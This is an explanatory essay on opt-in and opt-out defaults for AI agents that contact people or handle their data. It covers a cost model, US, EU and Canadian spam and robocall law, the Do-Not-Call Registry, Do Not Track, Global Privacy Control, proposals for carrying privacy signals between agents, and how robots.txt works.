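| Case | *B* | *C* | *e* | *s* | Opt-out does better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% |
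| Smaller benefit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Most who welcome it sign up | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 43% |
| More serious harm | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 69% |

The third row matters most for agents. People usually defend opt-out by arguing that those who would say yes never get round to it, but an agent can ask them a short question that is easy to answer. That raises *s*, and with it the share of people who must be willing for opt-out to be justified. The model doesn't include the burden of being asked, which is unrealistic if the act is only an email, because reading a request to send an offer takes about as long as reading the offer.

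Someone also has to estimate *p*, and under opt-out this will usually be the operator, who profits from a high estimate. The operator cannot estimate *p* by counting objections, because people who dislike the act often stay silent. A small trial in which the agent asks people directly would give better evidence, provided the operator does not assume that those who ignored the question would have said yes.

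### A thousand objections

The model covers one sender at a time. Any single operator can truthfully say that a 30-second objection is a small burden. But if 1,000 operators each send one message and each needs a separate objection, the recipient spends eight hours and twenty minutes objecting. As with the landlord who gets 4,000 enquiries about one apartment, no sender can fix the problem alone.

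More senders also bring more offers, but the benefits usually grow more slowly than the number of senders. A builder with room for three more jobs this year may be glad of the first ten enquiries, but the thousandth is worth almost nothing to him and still takes 30 seconds to object to. An opt-out rule that made sense when only a few firms could afford to write to strangers can therefore stop making sense when everyone has an agent, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

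Many people will sensibly choose not to object. If it takes five seconds to delete a message and 30 seconds to object, objecting saves time only if it prevents at least seven more messages from the same sender. A recipient who expects two or three is better off deleting them, so her silence means only that objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

Letting one objection bind many senders would cut the eight hours back to about 30 seconds. A browser signal sent to every website works this way, as does an opt-out that a platform sets for all the sites it hosts. But such a signal also has a default, and whoever chooses that default decides for everyone who doesn't change the setting.

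### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious fault is that it adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Suppose an agent publishes people's home addresses in a local directory. Nearly everyone may find this handy or harmless, but one woman is hiding from a violent former husband. If enough people benefit, the sum will favour opt-out whatever happens to her. She cannot rely on objecting afterwards, because he may already have seen her address. An average value for *C* hides cases like hers, and an operator that knows people only by their email addresses cannot tell which of them she is.

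Even without such a case, a favourable total does not give anyone permission, just as a shopkeeper's likely profit does not let a buyer leave $50 and take her lamp. If people have a right to decide who may use their money, private messages or name, the size of *p* does not settle whether an agent may go ahead without asking. The calculation is useful for acts that need no consent, such as an ordinary enquiry to a business, where the open question is how to limit the nuisance.

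The effort *e* also varies from person to person. Thirty seconds may be about right for an office worker at a keyboard, but it is too low for someone who reads the language poorly, uses a screen reader, or has to ask a relative for help with email. These people will object less often than others who dislike the act just as much, so an opt-out rule will expose them to more unwanted acts.

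## Spam and sales calls: unsubscribe links and do-not-call lists

A person who wants fewer unwanted messages can refuse each sender separately or put her name on a central list that every sender must check. Lawmakers tried separate refusals first. In 1967 the United States gave householders an unusually strong right to refuse mail from individual advertisers.

Under a U.S. law, a householder could ask the Post Office to order a sender to stop writing to him and to take his name off its mailing lists, but only after receiving an advertisement from that sender that he considered, "in his sole discretion", sexually provocative. Publishers, mail-order houses and mailing-list brokers challenged the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Rowan v. Post Office Dept* (1970). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department*, the court conceded that such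 orders would impede the flow of ideas but held that people's right to be let alone at home came first. Nobody reviewed the householder's opinion of what was provocative, so he could use the law against any advertiser. The court accepted that he might even use it to stop a dry goods catalogue.

Under both *Rowan* and *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), a stranger may approach someone once, and that person can then forbid further approaches. American email law works in much the same way. In *Martin*, the same court that later decided *Rowan* struck down a town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets, because it thought each householder should decide whether to receive them. *Rowan* therefore does not support a rule that mailers must ask first.

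### Three rules for commercial email

Congress passed the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, known as CAN-SPAM, in December 2003. It lets a company email an advertisement to a stranger without asking first. The message must identify its sender honestly, carry a truthful subject line and a postal address, and explain how to opt out of further mail. The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days after the message is sent, and the sender must comply within ten business days of a request. An AI agent can record an opt-out in under a second, so this deadline only gives it two more weeks to send unwanted mail.

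The CAN-SPAM Act overrode most state rules on commercial email, including a California law that would have required consent first, but it left state laws against deceptive email in place. Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* (2025) describes more than 20 recent complaints under one of these laws, each seeking $1,000 per email. Recipients cannot sue under CAN-SPAM, so they depend on government agencies, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

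Actual penalties can be far smaller. In August 2023 Experian Consumer Services agreed to pay $650,000 to settle a case brought by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. People had opened free Experian accounts to control who could see their credit reports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Permanent Injunction and $650,000 Civil Penalty Imposed on Experian Consumer Services*, the company sent them millions of advertising emails with no way to opt out. Assuming at least two million emails, the penalty was at most about 33 cents per email.

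The complaint also alleged that the emails looked like important news about the customer's account. One asked her to confirm that a certain car was hers. CAN-SPAM exempts most messages about an existing account or purchase from its opt-out rules. An operator whose agent decides which of its own messages are advertisements could easily misclassify advertisements as account messages and send them without an opt-out.

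Article 13 of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002, has the opposite default. A company needs a person's consent, as the GDPR defines it, before it sends her marketing by email. There is an exception for existing customers: a shop that got a customer's address when it sold her a lamp may advertise its own similar products to her, as long as it let her refuse at the time and lets her refuse again in every message. The directive requires consent only for marketing to individuals and lets each country decide how to protect companies. Germany, for instance, requires consent for marketing emails to companies too.

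Canada's anti-spam law, in force since July 2014, also requires consent first, but it infers consent from a wider range of conduct. A purchase implies consent for two years and an enquiry for six months. Publishing a business email address also implies consent, if the message concerns the owner's work and she has not refused unsolicited messages. The freelance designer who lists her address on her website has therefore consented under Canadian law, although on Simmons's account she has not. Canada also treats an email asking for consent as a commercial message, and British regulators have fined companies for sending such emails.

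The differences are easier to see with four emails that an agent might send:

| Email | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roofer's agent advertises to a homeowner he has never dealt with | Allowed until she refuses | Needs her consent first | Needs her consent first |
| The same agent advertises to last year's customer | Allowed until she refuses | Allowed for similar services if she has had the chance to refuse from the start | Allowed for two years after the purchase unless she refuses |
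| A homeowner's agent asks a roofer for a quote | Outside CAN-SPAM | Outside Article 13 | Exempt if the email contains only the enquiry |
| An agent sends a stranger a thank-you note that promotes nothing | Probably outside CAN-SPAM | Probably outside Article 13 | Probably outside the law |

These laws regulate advertising, not unwanted email in general, because when legislators wrote them few people had a reason to write to thousands of strangers except to sell something. A thank-you note from an agent doesn't need an unsubscribe link, and a stranger who tells the agent to stop has no right under CAN-SPAM to make it obey. That could change if the note also promoted the company behind the agent. CAN-SPAM's test is whether advertising is the message's primary purpose, while in Canada it is enough for commerce to be one of its purposes.

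### One list for every caller

American telephone rules also began by making people refuse each company separately. From 1992, each company that made sales calls had to keep a list of people who had told it to stop. The FTC came to think this left too much work to the people being called, who had to answer every company at least once. In June 2003 it opened the National Do Not Call Registry, where a single free registration covers most sales callers. People added more than 10 million numbers in four days, according to an FTC statement quoted in Newswav's *Over 250 million spam numbers have been logged*.

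A company that wants to make sales calls subscribes to the registry each year and downloads the registered numbers for the area codes it plans to call. It deletes those numbers from its calling list and repeats the check at least every 31 days. The first five area codes are free (TCPAWorld, *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees*, 2026). Since October 2026, each additional area code has cost $85 a year, up to $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*, 2026). A roofer whose agent calls homes in two or three area codes can check the list for free.

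Registration does not stop every call. Charities and political groups are largely exempt, and a company may call a customer for 18 months after a purchase unless she tells it to stop. The registry covers only personal numbers, so a shopkeeper cannot use it to stop sales calls to the shop. Telemarketers argued that the registry violated their right to free speech, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2004, relying partly on *Rowan*.

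The registry held about 259 million numbers at the end of September 2025, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book*. That is roughly three for every four US residents, although one person can register several. The FTC received 2,085,133 complaints in the 2024 fiscal year, and Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) gives 2.6 million for 2025. That is still about 48% below the roughly five million received in 2021. Complaint counts are a rough guide to the number of unwanted calls, since they also depend on how many people bother to complain.

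Most of the 2025 complaints were about illegal robocalls, which use a recorded or artificial voice, and relatively few were about live salespeople. Sales robocalls require written permission even when the number is not on the registry, so these callers were already ignoring a stricter rule. A firm with a known name and money to lose will pay for its subscription and check the list, but a fraudster who hides his number won't, and the list doesn't help anyone find him.

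Regulators have also put pressure on the companies that carry the calls. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, voted in November 2026 to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to US numbers. A comparable step for agents would be to cut off an operator's access to an email service or a phone line.

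Rules for phone calls may also fail to cover newer ways of reaching people. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that text messages are not "telephone calls" in private lawsuits under the do-not-call law. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* calls this the first appeals ruling on the question. The ruling binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Holland & Knight (2026) adds that people may still be able to sue under state law. The ruling matters for agents because much of what they send is text.

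### Why there is no do-not-email list

The phone registry was so popular that Congress used CAN-SPAM to order the FTC to plan an equivalent for email. In June 2004 the FTC advised against it, saying that a registry would not reduce spam and might increase it. iTnews' *FTC forgoes anti-spam register* reports that the agency had studied three designs. The first two were a list of individual addresses and a list of whole domains, such as every address at one company. The third would have required marketers to send unsolicited email through an independent service, which would have dropped any message to a registered person.

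The main danger of a do-not-spam list was that spammers would use it to find people, as Timothy Muris, who chaired the FTC, argued in Datamation's *Do Not Spam List Great for Spammers*. A phone list reveals little, because an area code contains fewer than eight million usable numbers and a machine can dial them all. Email addresses are much harder to guess, so a list of working ones is valuable. Keeping the list secret would not have solved this, because a spammer could have submitted his mailing list for checking and seen which addresses the registry removed.

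The FTC also could not have punished misuse, because in 2004 a sender could easily forge the sender address on an email. In its report, the FTC therefore treated authentication, a technical way to verify where a message comes from, as a precondition for any registry. *FTC Says No to DNE Registry (for now)* (Holland, 2004) quotes a passage saying that a registry would be "doomed to fail" without it. The FTC added that once authentication was in place, better enforcement and filtering might make a registry unnecessary. It held a conference on authentication that November.

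Something like this has since happened, largely through rules set by mail companies. Since 2024 Gmail has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them and to offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail. A company that ignores these rules risks having its mail sent to spam folders, which may worry it more than the remote chance of prosecution. But the threshold suits bulk marketers better than personal agents. If 10,000 people each had an agent that sent 50 messages a day, the agents would send 500,000 messages a day in total, but no one person would come near the threshold.

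A shared list of people who do not want to hear from AI agents would have both of the problems the FTC identified. A dishonest operator could use the list to find targets, and recipients would need a way to tell which operator was responsible for a message. Authentication solves only part of the second problem. It can confirm that an email came from a homeowner's account, but not whether she or her agent wrote it.

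### Calls in an artificial voice

US law requires prior consent for many automated calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits calls to cellphones and home landlines in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without that consent, except in emergencies and certain exempt cases. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested that they skip the primary. The next month, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA.

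Sales calls in an artificial voice require written consent, even when a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024). The Texas Bankers Association's *FCC rules consent required for AI use* (2024) quotes the FCC ruling out an exemption for technology that claims to be as good as a live agent, so an AI caller that can hold a conversation is treated no more leniently than a recording. But a company doesn't need consent merely to write text with AI, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) notes. A roofer's AI agent therefore needs a homeowner's written consent to speak its advertisement to her over the phone, but can email her the same words without asking.

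The consent requirement does not depend on whether the call is welcome. It generally does not cover business landlines, so an agent may call a restaurant's landline to book a table. It does apply if the agent calls a plumber's cellphone to offer him work, though he has arguably consented by advertising the number, since the FCC has long treated giving out a phone number as permission to call it. In Europe, Article 13 requires consent for marketing calls by automated systems but lets each country choose its own rule for human callers.

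The American rule has become less secure since 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to dispute whether a generated copy of a real person's voice is "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that callers still need consent. That seems the better reading, because a court can call a computer-generated voice artificial without relying on the FCC.

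Political callers may get an exemption. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political groups call cellphones with AI voices without prior consent, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the group's proposed conditions. A caller could ring the same number at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The limits would apply to each caller separately, so 40 groups could together call the same voter 120 times in 30 days, and she would have to opt out with each group to stop all the calls.

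ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports two opposing views of the request. David McIntosh, who leads Club for Growth, argued that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a call about a parcel, which the FCC already exempts. His comparison leaves out that a person who gets a call about a parcel has usually ordered something. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections.

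The FCC notice also covers a petition from Joe Shields about systems that send thousands of texts an hour while a person only clicks "send". He wants the FCC to treat these systems as automatic diallers, which need the recipient's consent. If it declines, an operator might avoid the consent rule by having someone click to approve each of an agent's texts without reading it.

New FCC rules on withdrawing consent took effect on November 25, 2026. Previously, callers had to honour a refusal made in any reasonable way. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) explains that a caller may now accept refusals by one route only, such as a website or a keypress, if it clearly says so in the call or text. The caller may also keep sending other kinds of informational messages after a person refuses one kind. Refusing a marketing call still stops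 all marketing from that caller.

The second change has a good reason behind it. Someone who stops payment reminders may still want her bank's fraud alerts, as the FCC noted in a September draft of *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). The case for a single opt-out route is weaker when an AI agent makes the call. Companies had complained that staff often had to process unusual refusals by hand, but an agent can understand "please don't ring me again" as easily as a keypress. The new rule could still let the agent's operator disregard the request.

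### Whether the laws reduced unwanted messages

The phone registry has the clearest record of success, at least in its early years. In a Harris poll from January 2004, 92% of people who had registered reported fewer sales calls. People's memories are imperfect, but a figure that high would be very unlikely if the registry had done nothing. Internet calling later made it cheap to call millions of people from abroad, and complaints rose to a peak in 2017.

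CAN-SPAM had no comparable success. Six months after Congress passed it, industry experts widely agreed that people were getting more spam than ever, according to eWeek. In 2009, the criminologist Alex Kigerl analysed spam from before and after the law and found no observable effect on its volume. Unsubscribe links work well with reputable senders. When the FTC tested large online shops in 2005, 89% honoured every opt-out request. But in 2002 it found that 63% of the removal links and addresses in a sample of spam did not work.

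Reported results are somewhat better for opt-in laws. After Canada's law took effect, the security company Cloudmark reported that spam from Canada had fallen by about 37% and that Canadians were receiving about 29% less email of all kinds. People presumably wanted some of the email that stopped. The European Commission reported in 2006 that the Dutch regulator had cut domestic spam by 85% with a staff of five. Neither result isolates the effect of requiring consent, because enforcement and spam filters were changing too. Both also concern senders within the regulator's reach, while much of the spam people received came from other countries.

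An opt-out list may even lead to more sales calls for people who do not join it. In *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* (2015), Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png found that American places with more early do-not-call registrations also had more later ones. They attributed this to telemarketers turning to the households that had not yet registered.

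## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

A person's browser can refuse many companies on her behalf by sending the refusal to each website she visits, so she does not have to put her name on a list. In 2007 a group of consumer and privacy organisations asked the FTC for a web version of the do-not-call registry, which they named Do Not Track. Their plan used a list of advertisers' servers that browsers could block. Jonathan Mayer and Arvind Narayanan of Stanford and Sid Stamm of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, later proposed a simpler design without a list.

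### What the browser sends

When someone opens a web page, her browser sends a request to the site's server. The request includes short lines of text called headers, which give details such as her preferred language. Do Not Track added one more:

`DNT: 1`

A news page may also contain images and scripts from dozens of other companies, and the browser sends each company a separate request with the same header. These companies do most of the tracking. An advertising firm with a script on both a news site and a medical site can link a browser's visits to the two sites by using a cookie, a small identifier that the firm stored in the browser earlier.

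The header doesn't block anything, so the advertising firm still receives the request and the cookie. The header has no effect unless somebody has programmed the firm's server to respond to it, and that programmer has to decide what the header rules out. For example, the firm might stop using browsing history to choose ads but keep recording it, or it might keep only what it needs to detect fraud.

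*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final text of the standard, gave the header two values. A 1 meant the user preferred not to be tracked, and a 0 meant she preferred to allow it. If she had expressed no preference, the browser was to send no header. The standard also gave sites a way to report whether they tracked visitors, but it did not specify what a site had to do when it received a 1, leaving that to other documents.

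This design avoids the main danger of a do-not-email list, because there is no central file for a dishonest company to steal. A smaller weakness is that the header is set separately in each browser, so someone who turns it on at her desk may still send no signal from her phone.

### The failure of Do Not Track

Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added the Do Not Track setting in 2011, and Chrome added it in November 2012. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, formed a working group of browser makers, advertising firms, researchers and privacy advocates to settle the details. The members could not agree on what "tracking" meant. A draft from W3C (2013) defined it as collecting and retaining data across several parties' sites in a form that somebody could link to a particular user or device. A note beneath the definition said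 that it was provisional and that the group had not reached consensus.

A great deal of money depended on how Do Not Track was worded. In July 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a consortium of the largest American advertising associations, proposed that companies keep less information about the specific pages a person had visited but still be allowed to collect and use the person's presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) reports that the working group rejected this after nearly two years of discussion, thousands of emails and eight meetings in person. To a privacy advocate, a signal that let advertisers keep building interest profiles would hardly have counted as Do Not Track.

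The alliance then left. It wrote in a letter, reprinted in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group*, that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. In a poll of the remaining participants, 26 of them, a majority of those who answered, opposed continuing on the terms the group's leaders had proposed, according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog quotes.

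A second dispute had begun in 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, argued in Next TV's *Advertiers Concerned Over Explorer Default Do-Not-Track* that people should make "a conscious choice to share information" in return for personalised ads. Windows 8 mentioned the setting during installation and let people change it, but the signal was turned on for anyone who accepted the express settings.

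Advertisers felt that Microsoft had broken a bargain. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*, the alliance said it had agreed at a White House event that February to honour Do Not Track as long as browsers did not make it the default. In October it announced that its members need not honour a signal that a browser had set automatically, and that nobody would penalise them for ignoring one. AdExchanger's *Do Not Track on by Default Do Not Honor Says DAA* quotes a statement that such a signal represented "browser-manufacturer choice". Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, submitted a patch to Apache, a widely used web server program, that would discard the Do Not Track header from Internet Explorer 10.

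Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in 2015. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019, citing too little deployment and no sign that browsers or advertisers planned to deploy it more widely. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use the header to help tell browsers apart. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

Microsoft's default gave advertisers a good public reason to ignore the signal, but it probably did not decide the outcome. A year later, the group still could not define tracking, and companies seldom risked anything by ignoring even a signal that a user had deliberately sent. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, attribute Do Not Track's failure to its reliance on self-regulation. They point out that P3P, an earlier standard in which websites described their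 data practices in machine-readable form, had also failed for lack of enforcement.

### The same kind of signal, backed by law

A coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 2020. The technology is almost the same as Do Not Track's, and the browser sends the header `Sec-GPC: 1` with each request. According to *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026), the signal means that a site should not sell the visitor's data, share it with third parties or use it to target ads in another context. A shop can still keep its own record of what the visitor looked at.

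Global Privacy Control takes its narrower meaning from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which has given residents a right to opt out of the sale of their data since 2020. Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck, the signal's editors, explain that its designers meant it as a way for people to exercise that right. The designers did not need advertisers to agree on a definition of tracking because the legislature had already defined a sale.

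In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the first public case. California's attorney general alleged that Sephora had ignored Global Privacy Control signals while letting other companies collect its customers' data in exchange for advertising and analytics services. Sephora had told customers it did not sell their data, but the state treated this exchange as a sale even without a cash price.

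Enforcement has since become more frequent. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep against businesses that ignored GPC, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* (2025). De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026) describes a $910,986 settlement with the vehicle maker Polaris over ignored browser signals and other faults. Investigators from CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, had clicked "Decline All" on Polaris's website and watched a Meta tracking script run anyway.

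Hertz agreed to a $1.55 million fine in November 2026, partly for failing to process the signals. It must now also test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). CalPrivacy separately fined the clothing company Filson only $217,987, because Filson could not afford more, but ordered it to stop passing data from visitors' devices to advertising firms until it could certify that it complied. Such an order may matter more than the fine to a business that depends on targeted ads.

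California law already required websites to recognise the signal, but, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) notes, browser makers had no duty to offer it. The Opt Me Out Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, will require every desktop and mobile browser to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal, starting January 1, 2027. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) reports that a reasonable person must be able to find and configure the setting easily.

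CalPrivacy (2026) also opened formal rulemaking on December 4, 2026. The proposed rules would name GPC explicitly and require businesses to honour a signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. A tracker that runs before the site reads the header has already sent the data. The public can comment until January 20, 2027.

### How many sites comply

The newest large test comes from webXray, a company that audits websites for trackers. In March 2026 it examined 7,634 sites and found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases, according to Rijo. TechRadar's *Stop selling or sharing my personal information* (2026) reports that 194 advertising services still set tracking cookies after receiving the signal. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray has a commercial interest in finding violations, since it sells its product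 to lawyers who bring privacy cases. A cookie also doesn't prove a sale, because a company could use one only to count visits.

Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* describes a test in which testers visited 40 online retailers with GPC on, then looked for those retailers' ads on other sites. Twelve retailers appeared to target them anyway. This method can miss violations, since a retailer may sell a visitor's data without the visitor later seeing its ads.

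In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues repeatedly checked 11,708 sites by reading the codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Kochar and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, describe the trend as steady but slow improvement. Outsiders can read these codes but cannot see what a site's advertising partners then do with the data.

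More than 385,000 websites declared support for GPC in August 2026, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026). These declarations are only promises, and Amazon's opt-out figures on the same page are better evidence that people use the signal. Amazon received about 349.5 million requests in 2025 to opt out of targeted advertising based on activity across sites, most of them from visits with GPC already on. One person can account for many such visits, but few people would have opened a form on each one, so the total shows how much easier a browser signal makes it to refuse.

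### If silence can mean yes, can it mean no?

Many of the people whose browsers send GPC never switched it on, because some privacy browsers, such as Brave and DuckDuckGo, send it by default. The advertisers' complaint about Internet Explorer 10 was partly right, and it still needs an answer. If 20 out of 100 people would turn a signal on, then leaving it off by default means 20 browsers send it, each because someone decided to. When the signal is on by default, nearly all 100 may send it, and a website's operator cannot tell which 20 people would have chosen it. Fielding and Singer also warned that a preset signal would make the header meaningless.

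The same reasoning applies to a missing header. When the signal is off by default, the 80 browsers that send nothing belong partly to people who like personalised ads and partly to people who have never opened the settings menu. Advertisers wanted to keep tracking all 80. The Association of National Advertisers argued that a default of "off" gave consumers "a real choice", but that default required a deliberate act only from people who objected to tracking.

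A person's silence is no better evidence of consent than of refusal. But when a company needs consent, a person can withhold it by doing nothing. For example, nobody may borrow a sleeping woman's car just because she hasn't refused. Under an opt-in rule, silence leaves the company without permission, and a signal that is on by default only indicates that. Under an opt-out rule, the company is free to act until it receives the signal, so a lawmaker can reasonably require the person to do something to send it.

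The dispute over Internet Explorer was about whether tracking needs permission, which a browser setting cannot settle. European law generally requires consent for tracking cookies, so websites there must treat a visitor who has not answered as having refused. Websites therefore ask every visitor, which is why Europeans see so many consent banners. PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first* describes a 2026 study of whether GPC could give visitors' answers automatically, as the EU revises its rules.

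Where the law does not settle whether silence counts as consent, treating it as a refusal is safer because that mistake is easier to correct. A site that wrongly assumes a refusal loses some advertising revenue, but it is already in contact with the visitor and can ask her permission to recover that revenue. If it wrongly assumes agreement, she may never find out, and no one can retrieve data that has reached dozens of companies. However, the site may keep asking until she gives in, as American banks did with overdraft coverage. CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) limits this by making a business wait at least 12 months before it again asks someone who has opted out.

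A default-on signal can also backfire if compliance is voluntary. Advertisers had nothing to gain by obeying Do Not Track. They might have tolerated losing the minority who chose it, but losing almost everyone who used Internet Explorer would have cost them far more. This problem is much smaller when a regulator can fine advertisers for ignoring the signal, though a legislature may also be less willing to make the signal binding if it expects every browser to send it.

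American rules have compromised by sometimes treating the choice of a product as a choice to send the signal. In the Do Not Track standard's example, opening a browser called "SuperFred" expresses no view on tracking, but opening one called "UltraPrivacyFred" might. W3C's draft *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) accepts signals from tools that send them by default, possibly because most of their users would expect it. Colorado accepts a default signal from a tool marketed for privacy, but not from one that came preinstalled. California's Opt Me Out Act requires browser makers to offer a setting that people can configure, but not to turn it on. Californians who never change the setting in an ordinary browser will therefore probably continue to send no signal.

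California's draft rules also deal with silence after a refusal. In one example, Angela logs in to a shop's website with an opt-out signal on, and later logs in from another device without it. The shop cannot treat the missing signal as consent, because it knows who she is and that she has opted out. But if she belongs to a loyalty programme that depends on selling her data, the shop may ask whether she means to leave the programme. If she does not answer, it may ignore her signal for that programme, and her earlier agreement stays in force.

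### Passing the signal from one agent to another

A browser is a convenient place to attach a preference because every request passes through it, but AI agents often have no equivalent. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks her agent to book a trip. The agent reads her calendar and hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes her name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. She may not know that the hotel's agent and the booking system are involved.

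Agents commonly communicate through two protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Kochar and colleagues found that neither has a field for privacy preferences. In October 2026 they proposed putting the GPC signal in a general-purpose field called "meta" and built eight prototypes to test this and related controls.

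One prototype plans a five-day trip to Japan. The user's agent sends the request to a search agent, which passes its results to another agent that writes the itinerary. By default, the system saves the trip to the user's profile and logs the interaction. If the user opts out, every message and tool call carries an opt-out signal, and the server that holds the profile blocks both records, but the user still gets the same itinerary.

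Another prototype applies the preference to actions. An agent books a weekend away in six steps, including buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to an airline. Under the platform's default settings, four of the six steps go ahead without the user's approval. With her preferences set, the agent must ask before any step she has not expressly allowed, and it does not act if she is not there to answer. The design always treats the user's silence as a refusal, though not necessarily anyone else's.

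The prototypes show that software can carry and apply the signal when every part of the chain cooperates. In real use, any agent might fail to pass the signal on, and later recipients would then have no way to know that the user objected. If each agent passed it on 95% of the time, the signal would survive five hand-offs only about 77% of the time.

An opt-out signal may protect the user less than she expects, even when it arrives. In a third prototype, an agent researches a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that honour the signal stop logging the visit, but the AI company between the user and the publishers still records which sites the agent contacted and what it asked them. If that company also records that the user opted out, it holds one more piece of data about her. Later agents may not know who she is, in which case they cannot connect her opt-out with an account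 she already has with them.

She also can't easily check what happened. If an agent runs on her own computer, she can inspect it and see whether it kept a file. If it runs on a company's servers, she has to trust the company. Kochar and colleagues note that a recipient's acknowledgment of a preference does not prove that the recipient complied. They recommend avoiding intermediaries whose declared practices conflict with the user's wishes, even if the task takes longer.

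Current law also probably would not protect a signal in this form. California requires businesses to obey signals in a format that they commonly use and recognise, such as an HTTP header. A custom entry in the "meta" field would probably not qualify until many companies had adopted it, and Rijo (2026) observes in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* that the proposal does not oblige any company to do so. Regulators could name such a format in their rules, as CalPrivacy now proposes to do with GPC.

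All eight prototypes carry the preferences of the agent's own user. If her calendar mentions that a friend is having surgery during the trip, the signal might stop the travel company from selling that fact, but only because the user had opted out. A GPC signal in the friend's own browser would make no difference, because that browser is not involved in the exchange between the agent and the company.

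## Robots.txt: from search crawlers to AI agents

Visitors to a website can use Global Privacy Control to signal their wishes. Website owners have had their own signal, the robots.txt file, since 1994. Its designers intended it for programs that go through whole sites by following links. AI companies now have to decide whether it also applies to an assistant that opens one page because someone asked it to.

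### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, usually by following links from one page to the next. Before it reads anything else on a site, it should fetch the file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. A potter who sells bowls from her own website might publish this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /customers/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /photos/
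Allow: /photos/shop.jpg
```

Each group of rules begins with the name of the crawler it applies to, and the asterisk covers every crawler the file does not name. ExampleBot follows only the rules under its own name. It must skip the photos but may take the picture of the shop, because the longer, more specific rule takes precedence. Other crawlers may take the photos but must skip the customer pages.

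Once the potter names ExampleBot in its own group, the general group no longer applies to it. By adding a rule to restrict the crawler, she has unintentionally let it into her customer pages, and she would have to repeat the first rule under its name to keep it out. If a company launches a new crawler next month, only her general rules will apply to it until she learns its name and adds a group for it.

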